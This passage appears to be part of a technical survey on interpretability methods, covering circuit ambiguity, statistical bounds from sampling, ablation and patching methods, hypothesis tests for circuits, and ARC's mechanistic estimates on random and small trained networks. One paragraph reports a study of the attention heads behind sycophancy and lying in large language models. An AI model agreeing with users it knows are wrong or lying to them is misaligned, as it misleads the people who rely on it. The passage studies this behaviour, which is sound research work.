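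Méloux and colleagues found similar ambiguity in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used Boolean functions and networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation, and tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced it perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start from a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network whose activations correspond to its steps. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. Larger networks may be less ambiguous because they perform more varied tasks, or more ambiguous because they have more redundant parts, but nobody can enumerate their explanations to find out.

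Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. For practical purposes, it may be enough that the explanation predicts what the network does and lets people control it. If understanding does require a unique explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria than agreement. Méloux and colleagues also mention judging explanations by several criteria together, so that each criterion rules out some candidates.

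All 16 circuits in the XOR network predict the intact network's output, but explanations based on different circuits can imply different effects when someone edits the network. Setting v2 to zero changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2. The explanation based on {v2, v4} implies this change, while the one based on {v1} implies that nothing will change. Setting v1 to zero instead makes the network always output 0, as the {v1} explanation implies, while the {v2, v4} explanation implies no change. Each explanation is right about edits to its own components but wrong about edits to the other's. Either is therefore enough for predicting the intact network's output, but anyone who wants to edit the network needs to know about both.

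## What sampling, perturbation and sensitivity analysis can establish

Most claims about subgraphs of large language models rest on experiments, because a proof would take too much computation or because nobody can state the property formally. Researchers run the network on sampled inputs, overwrite some of its activations, or measure how strongly the output responds to each component. Some of these experiments give exact statistical guarantees, but only about failure rates and averages, so the subgraph may still behave quite differently on rare inputs.

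### Bounds from random samples

Suppose we test a subgraph on n inputs drawn independently from some distribution, and it never fails. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn) because 1 − p is at most e^(−p). So if p is above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests will end without a failure. In this sense, we have 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For a thousand inputs, the bound is 0.3%, whatever the size of the network.

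The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Take the two-input example,

g(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2),

and count an error above 0.029 as a failure. On uniformly random inputs from the unit square, g fails about 0.17% of the time. But if the rest of the network only ever sends g pairs of numbers between 0.95 and 1, and these are uniform too, the failure rate is about 42%. A test on the whole square would not have warned us.

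The inputs also have to be independent. A thousand prompts made from ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten prompts if the template determines whether the subgraph fails. The test has to use inputs that weren't used to choose the circuit, because selection invalidates the bound. If researchers test 20 candidate circuits that each have a failure rate of 3/n, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 64%.

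A similar guarantee exists for averages. If a score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within √(1.84/n) of the average of n samples, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 samples, the margin is 0.014.

### A spike that samples can miss

Now add three ReLUs to g:

s(x1) = 2000·ReLU(x1 − 0.7) − 4000·ReLU(x1 − 0.7005) + 2000·ReLU(x1 − 0.701).

This function is zero up to x1 = 0.7, climbs to 1 at 0.7005, and is zero again above 0.701. The sum g + s is as close to max(x1, x2) as before on 99.9% of the square, but at x1 = 0.7005 it is off by about 1.

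A uniformly random input lands in the spike with probability 0.001, so 1,000 samples all miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A tester who counts errors above 0.03 as failures, and misses the spike, would report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. This bound is correct, because g alone never has an error above 0.03 and the spike covers only 0.1% of the square. But it would be wrong to conclude that the error never exceeds 0.03. About 3,000 samples would give a 95% chance of hitting the spike, but a spike this narrow in both inputs would need about 3 million.

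With the weights, we can find the spike immediately by evaluating g + s at 0.7, 0.7005 and 0.701, the breakpoints where the three ReLUs switch. For large networks, listing the breakpoints takes as much computation as the proofs described earlier. The spike hardly matters if we only care about the average output, because it adds just 0.0005 to that average.

### Different ablations answer different questions

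To find out what a component contributes, researchers overwrite its value and measure the change in the output. The result depends on the new value. The last column of the table shows the average absolute change in max(x1, x2) when each method overwrites x1, where x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Method | New value | Question | Change in max(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if the component wrote nothing? | 0.167 |
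| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | What if it stopped varying? | 0.125 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random other input | What if its value had nothing to do with this input? | 0.167 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without its information? | 0.125 |
| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen, matched input | Does it carry what distinguishes the two inputs? | Depends on the pair |
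| Causal scrubbing | Values from inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent | Does the explanation include everything that matters? | Depends on the explanation |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero ablation with mean ablation and found zero ablation too aggressive, because the submodel extracted with it needed more components to keep its performance.

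Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that overwriting a value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while what they call spoofing inserts false information. If x1 is 0.2 and x2 is 0.5, replacing x1 with 0.9 raises their maximum from 0.5 to 0.9. Spoofing causes this error, since x1 was irrelevant to the original answer.

Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. In zero, mean and resample ablation, the replacement value doesn't depend on the current input, so the average loss is an average over fixed values and can't be lower than the loss for the best fixed value, which optimal ablation uses. Any excess over the optimal loss must therefore be spoofing. When Li and Janson ablated components of GPT-2 small on the name-completion prompts described earlier, the optimal loss for the median component was 11% of the loss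 under zero ablation, 18% under resampling and 33% under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the older methods there came from bad replacement values.

Patching from a matched prompt also reduces spoofing, because the two prompts share most of their words. In the same experiment, it ranked components much as optimal ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907. But each prompt needs a suitable partner, which Li and Janson consider difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks.

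Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation rather than a single component. The explanation must state which features of the input each component's value depends on. The method then replaces each component's value with the value it takes on another, randomly chosen input that shares those features. If the explanation includes everything that matters, performance should stay about the same.

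For example, someone might claim that the output of g depends only on the larger of its two inputs. We could test this by replacing (0.3, 0.8) with (0.8, 0.1), which keeps the larger input at 0.8 and changes the output from 0.792 to 0.817. No such swap on the unit square changes the output by more than 0.04, so the claim holds up well. But the square of g would also pass this kind of test, because the claim covers only what the output depends on, not how.

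### Redundant components

Suppose a later part of the network takes the maximum of two components, a and b, which always have the same positive value. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero changes every output.

Resample ablation gives a different result for the same pair. Half the time, the new value of a is larger than b, so the maximum changes. This shows that a can influence the output, though the model doesn't need it.

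*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the philosophical term overdetermination for cases like this, where several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. It describes such cases as common in neural networks and cites the "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate for an ablated one. Testing groups of components would reveal more of these cases, but the number of possible groups rises quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

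### Unnatural activations

An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. Consider

g(x1, x2) + 5·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2).

On the unit square, the extra unit is always off and the network equals g. Suppose a researcher starts from (0.5, 0.5) and multiplies x1 by 4 to test whether the output follows. The output rises to about 4.5, which seems to confirm that the network tracks the larger input. But 2.5 of that comes from the extra unit, which plays no part in normal operation.

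*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, and finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers but "pernicious" if it activates something new, and nobody knows which has happened in a real network.

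In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such units in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each unit has a threshold slightly higher than any input it receives on the benchmark prompts, so it stays inactive until an intervention pushes the model out of its usual range. Switching the planted units off shows whether an intervention depended on them. Liu and Chen tested whether common warning signs could identify, among about 1.4 million interventions, those that succeeded through a planted pathway.

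Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect successes that came from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each detection method by the probability that it gives a random success of this kind a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", two distance measures used in earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes through planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

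A common check is whether an intervention keeps activations close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions did so in both direction and length, and concludes that generic disruption of the model can't explain its results. Such a check may rule out gross damage, but it does not show that the intervention used the normal mechanism.

Liu and Chen had more success looking further downstream. Their test limits later neurons to the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Causal scrubbing is vulnerable to the same problem because it combines values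 from different real inputs, which can produce a combination that no single input would.

Interventions tuned by an optimizer seem particularly prone to finding hidden pathways. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in activation space such that swapping two inputs' components along it also swaps their answers. When Liu and Chen ran this search on the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. This is to be expected, because the search rewards the right answer regardless of how the model reaches it.

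The problem may be rare in models without planted units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a search that excluded the directions carrying the genuine signal still sometimes succeeded, and about 30% of its successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range neurons. The true rates could be higher because the test can miss abnormal combinations.

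### Gradients and attribution patching

According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computing exact scores by overwriting components one at a time takes two runs of the model for every edge and every sample. Attribution patching estimates the same effects by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* explains that the edge version scores every edge of the model on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together.

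A gradient describes a function's behavior only near one input. At (0.5, 0.9), the ReLU in g is off, so the slope in x1 is zero and attribution patching predicts that raising x1 to 1 will have no effect. But the output rises from 0.891 to 1.029, because the ReLU switches on at x1 = 0.865. Li and Janson point out that averaging gradients over many inputs doesn't make them less local.

As a compromise, integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the old and the new input. At x1 = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the slope of g is 0 at four points and 1.02 at the other, so the average is 0.204. Multiplying this by the change of 0.5 in x1 gives an estimated effect of 0.102. The true effect is 0.138, and more points would give a closer estimate.

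Integrated gradients have a further source of error for components inside the network, because they give every point on the path equal weight even though an activation may change slowly along one part and quickly along another. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the activation is a = x² and the output is a². The output rises by 1, but integrated gradients give the activation a score of 2/3. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes weighting the slope at each point by how fast the activation is changing there. The resulting score, known as conductance, is 1 in this example, which is correct. When an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the true effect of patching them, which integrated gradients sometimes fail to do.

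### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure sensitivity over a whole distribution of inputs. They assume that the inputs are independent and divide up the variance of the output Y. The first-order index of X1 is the share of the variance that X1 explains by itself,

S1 = Var(E[Y | X1]) / Var(Y).

The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every input except X1 is known,

T1 = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X1)] / Var(Y).

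The difference between the first-order index S and the total index T is due to interactions. An example is Y = X1·X2, where the inputs are independent and have mean zero and variances σ1² and σ2². If we know only X1, the expected value of Y is X1 times the mean of X2, which is zero for every value of X1. So S1 = 0, and by symmetry S2 = 0. If we know only X2, the remaining variance of Y is X2²·σ1², which averages σ1²·σ2². This is the entire variance of Y, so T1 = 1, and likewise T2 = 1.

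A one-at-a-time test would miss this. If we hold X2 at its mean of zero and vary X1, the output never changes, and the same happens the other way round. We would conclude that neither input matters, when both are essential.

Resample ablation detects the interaction if we measure the change on each input. When we replace X1 with an independent draw, the squared change in Y averages 2·σ1²·σ2². Dividing half of this average by the variance of Y gives the total index of X1, which is 1. The same formula gives the total index for any function of independent inputs. If we compare only the average output before and after the replacement, we again detect no effect, because both averages are zero.

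Like failure rates, the indices depend on the input distribution. If X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 1, each input to the same product has a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7. The indices can also fail to reveal rare behaviour. The spike at x1 = 0.7005 hardly affects them because it adds less than 1% to the variance of g.

Sobol indices are harder to apply inside a network because, as Li and Janson note, internal components are often deterministically related. In the earlier example of two identical components a and b, knowing a determines the output, so its first-order index is 1. Knowing b also determines the output, so the total index of a is 0. This could not happen with independent inputs, where the total index is never smaller than the first-order index. A total index of 0 therefore does not show that a component inside a network is irrelevant.

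### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Each begins with a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data would be improbable if it were true. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

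- Equivalence: the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The probability that the circuit wins must be within 0.1 of ½.
- Independence: the null hypothesis is that once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: the null hypothesis, for each edge of the circuit, is that removing it matters more than removing an irrelevant edge at least 90% of the time. To obtain irrelevant edges, the test adds random paths to the circuit.

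In all three tests, the circuit passes if the null hypothesis is not rejected. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to transformers that a tool called Tracr compiled from short programs, so the true circuit is known. The other four come from trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of a given token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
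| Tracr: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern), toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name), toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (predicting a later year), GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are stronger evidence than the passes. A null hypothesis can go unrejected because it is true or because there is too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

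Two more lenient tests compare the circuit with random ones, and the circuit passes these tests if the null hypothesis is rejected. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. To pass with 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The name-completion and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the two toy-model circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. The partial necessity test requires that knocking out the circuit do more damage than knocking out a random circuit. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model.

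The published circuits are far better than chance, but the two from GPT-2 small are neither minimal nor complete. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the name-completion circuit with little effect on faithfulness. They also found that knocking out the entire model sometimes did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement activations came from similar prompts but not when they were zero, which suggests that the ablation method caused the result.

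Besides using random circuits as a comparison, researchers can run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and report only what exceeds that result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this method. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without the proper statistical corrections found brain regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's similar example for language models, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

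Such tests remain practical for very large models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads that matter most for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) with those that matter most for lying. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 5,120 heads, 51 of the top 72 were the same for both, where chance would give about one. The overlap might arise only because important heads are concentrated in the same layers, so the test shuffles head labels within each layer. None of 10,000 shuffles matched the observed overlap, either in this model or in the seven others tested. This is strong evidence that the overlap isn't due to chance, but it doesn't establish what the shared heads compute.

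### How much discovered circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how much a discovered circuit changes with the sample of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

The researchers first resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the discovery procedure each time. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Some of the variation was already present in the exact patching scores. For GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically varied across inputs by about half its mean, and with attribution patching the variation often exceeded the mean.

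In the version published in 2026, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits least, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799, although later papers cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing changes the circuit drastically. The comparison isn't exact, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks. Technical choices could matter far more than wording. On the greater-than task, two settings of the same algorithm produced Llama circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, even though their error rates were nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.20.

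*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds a separate circuit for each prompt and reports that wording has a strong effect on the circuits found. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The paper concludes that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because nobody can list all the ways of phrasing the task.

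Circuits with few edges in common can still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different but worked about equally well when tested on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Redundancy could explain this, since an algorithm that removes edges one at a time has to keep one of several equivalent routes, and small differences in the data may determine which.

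How informative a finding of "no difference" is depends on how well the test can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and checked that their method detected the difference. They also calculated that the smallest accuracy advantage the method had an 80% chance of detecting in the main experiment was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model. The method could have missed smaller differences.

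The two results don't contradict each other, because one study varied the template and the other varied only the tokens. *Demystifying Variance* also describes a prompt on which patching a circuit taken from another prompt encouraged singular verbs when it was meant to encourage plural ones. So some template differences seem to affect how the circuits work. To establish this for a particular pair of circuits, one has to test each on the other's prompts.

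Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also mislead because they divide by the full model's response, which may be close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found prompts with errors of 2,000% or more. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the relative error is 2,000%, although the outputs differ by only 0.2. Scores also depend on how finely the circuit is specified. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing edges of every component in a circuit, rather than only the selected ones, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

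Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. The certificates of Anani and colleagues, described in the previous section, go further by guaranteeing stability against a few edits to the dataset.

### When measurement works better than proof

Sampling often bounds an average over a distribution much more tightly than a proof does. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues with sequences of 20 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.884. If a model gets 9,950 of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality puts its accuracy above 0.98 with 95% confidence. Many users would prefer the sampling bound, even though it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the proof has none.

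Sampling is also the easiest way to make a claim about natural inputs. No formula separates ordinary English prompts from other token sequences, so a proof has to cover a simpler region that contains them. The boxes used by Ladner and Althoff, for instance, included many activation vectors that no sentence produces, and a property can fail on those vectors while holding for every real prompt. A random sample of real prompts avoids this problem, though the result may not hold if users later send different prompts.

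Measurement may be the only option for a large model. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on a few thousand prompts is routine, but the transformers that verifiers handled in the 2026 competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

Measurement can give statistical guarantees about properties that nobody has defined formally. Suppose someone claims that a unit detects sarcasm. We could take all the texts in a collection that activate the unit, draw 300 at random, and ask people whether each one is sarcastic. If they say yes every time, then with 95% confidence, the same people would reject at most 1% of all the texts in the collection that activate the unit. Their judgments take the place of a formal definition. To find out how much sarcasm the unit misses, we would need a second sample, from texts that don't activate it.

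Sampling becomes impractical when even a very low failure rate is unacceptable. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one input in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure, so estimating the probability of very rare outputs requires other methods.

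## Estimates computed from the weights without proof

A proof has to allow for the worst that every unexplained part of a network could do, and a sample can miss rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is developing methods that instead calculate an average from a network's weights, assuming that the unexplained parts are unrelated to each other. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. It has no proven error bound, so it can be wrong.

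Mathematicians also sometimes reason this way. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody knows of any pattern in them, so a tenth is the best guess. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu discussed this kind of reasoning in 2022 under the name "presumption of independence". ARC calls such arguments heuristic. If someone later finds a pattern, the estimate changes, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

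### One step of the calculation

Suppose we want the average output of the two-input example,

g(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2),

when both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The first term averages 0.495. For the second, let z = 1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2. The mean of z is μ = 0.02. To get its spread we assume that x1 and x2 are independent, which gives a variance of (1.02² + 0.98²)/12 and a standard deviation of σ = 0.408. We then make a further assumption, that z is Gaussian. For a Gaussian z,

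E[ReLU(z)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and φ(t) is its density at t. The formula gives 0.173, so the estimate for g is 0.668. The exact average is 0.672. The difference comes from the Gaussian assumption, since z really has a nearly triangular distribution. In a wide layer, z would be a sum of many terms, and such sums are usually closer to Gaussian.

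Suppose that the rest of the network always sends g two equal numbers. Then z is 0.04·x1, and the true average of the ReLU is 0.02. The calculation still gives 0.173 because it assumes that the inputs are independent. Someone who notices the correlation can correct the variance, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.0115 and the estimate to 0.0202.

In general, the method should start by assuming independence and add structure as someone finds it. It differs from a proof mainly in how it treats the remainder. In the Max-of-K proofs, worst-case error terms made the bounds loose. According to ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic counterpart to the cubic proof that approximates these error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but such estimates can be too high.

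A mechanistic estimator may run the network on some inputs, but unlike a sampling method, it can't assume without a reason that other inputs behave similarly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network with n-bit inputs whose average output should be 0 by a simple heuristic argument, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it has checked, until there is a reason to expect the same output on others. Many of ARC's methods don't run the network on any inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its researchers say they can confidently classify most cases.

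### The matching sampling principle

Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm has probability 10^−18, and random sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it once. But we can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. ARC notes that understanding the conditions themselves might reduce this number further.

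This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If one feature of the input triggers all three, the alarm goes off for one input in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single output. The estimator's error must be no larger than this, and it must run in roughly the time that N runs of the network take. It receives an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC gives the network a second input c and requires accurate averages for random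 values of c, which the explanation cannot depend on.

ARC's argument for the principle begins with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic estimates that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. With so many possible inputs, chance can't explain a gap that large. One possible cause is that several gates share an input. For example, (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) is true for 1/8 of inputs, but treating the two halves as independent gives 1/16. An explanation can include this fact. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that percentage, but if the explanation includes which bits matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations.

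The principle only requires estimates to do as well as sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC expects to do much better than sampling on them.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a method for measuring how much an explanation explains, called surprise accounting. It adds the bits of surprise in the explanation to the bits of surprise in whatever the explanation leaves unexplained. An event of probability p counts as log2(1/p) bits. The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

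| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss and carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs is true three quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR makes every TRUE less surprising. The explanation in the last row is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half. Because "A or not A" is always true, this explanation is also a proof, unlike those in the second and third rows.

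The total should be at least as many bits as the selection that produced the behaviour. If the two are equal, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation, and it defines full understanding as this equality. The comparison is easy for this circuit because ARC's researcher built it by copying and negating a random half. For a trained network, one can usually only guess how many bits of selection training applied.

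### Random networks

The best evidence for mechanistic estimates comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. They extend the calculation we did for g to whole layers. They start from the known input distribution and carry a summary of it through the network.

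The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. A matrix multiplication changes cumulants in a simple way. The method replaces a ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well when its input is Gaussian. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a smaller error in wide networks.

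Wu and colleagues prove that for a network of width n and fixed depth, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, though they believe it extends to ReLU. It also covers only the average error over random weights, so an estimate for a particular network has no guarantee.

In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current implementation does less well in running time, because operations that contribute little to the count take most of the time.

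The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was above 3, so that the average output became a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, sampling would usually find no such event, and its expected error would be larger than the error from guessing zero.

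This approach works particularly well for wide random networks. The covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks as 1/√n, so treating them as nearly independent is almost right, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments for a neuron's relation to itself, the error stopped falling as width increased.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

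ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened this problem to the public in 2026, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a compute limit, and may use any method, including sampling. ARC acknowledged in the announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows".

Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that one participant prepared from the write-ups with a language model's help, concludes that improved forms of sampling did best among the published entries. One entrant found that carrying only means and variances forward gave a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. Another traced the problem to errors in the means, which pass from layer to layer without shrinking and accumulate over all 32.

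Calculations from the weights still helped when combined with sampling. The published entry with the lowest raw error used a rough Gaussian calculation to sort neurons into those almost always off, those almost always on and those that could be either. It then concentrated its samples on the uncertain ones. But the leading entries had errors about 100 times smaller, and their teams published nothing, so we don't know what kind of method won.

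Phase 2 uses wider, shallower networks, with 1,024 units and 16 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the closing date as 17 October 2026. One entrant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes a weighted average of the two approaches, with three quarters of the weight on propagation and one quarter on sampling. The average had a smaller error than either approach alone on the 100 public test networks. This makes sense if their errors are largely unrelated, because they would then partly cancel when averaged.

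### AlgZoo: trained networks with a few hundred weights

Random networks contain no learned algorithm. To study small networks that do, ARC released *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons at each step.

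| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Only partly understood |

With two numbers, x0 and x1, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC built a version of the smallest network by hand that always finds it. After the network reads x0, its two neurons hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0). Subtracting the second from the first gives x0, so after the next step the neurons can hold ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1). Subtracting the second of these from the first gives the score for the first position, x1 − x0. The score for the second position is x0 − x1, so the first position has the higher score exactly when x0 is smaller.

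The trained network does nearly the same. Its two scores differ by a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. The answer is right if this difference is positive when x0 is larger and negative when x1 is larger. In the four regions that lie entirely on one side of the line x0 = x1, it is enough to check which of a0 and a1 is larger. The line passes through the other two regions, so the network is accurate there only if a0 and a1 are almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048.

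In each of these two regions, the network is wrong in a thin wedge between the line x0 = x1 and the line a0·x0 = a1·x1. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they cover about 1/13,000 of a full circle. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the rate ARC measured. Matching this estimate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

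ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks it plausible that training applied about as much selection, and so calls the network fully understood.

This analysis checks every region, which quickly becomes impractical as sequences get longer. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by exploiting approximate symmetries and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. Neither approach is enough for the 432-parameter network.

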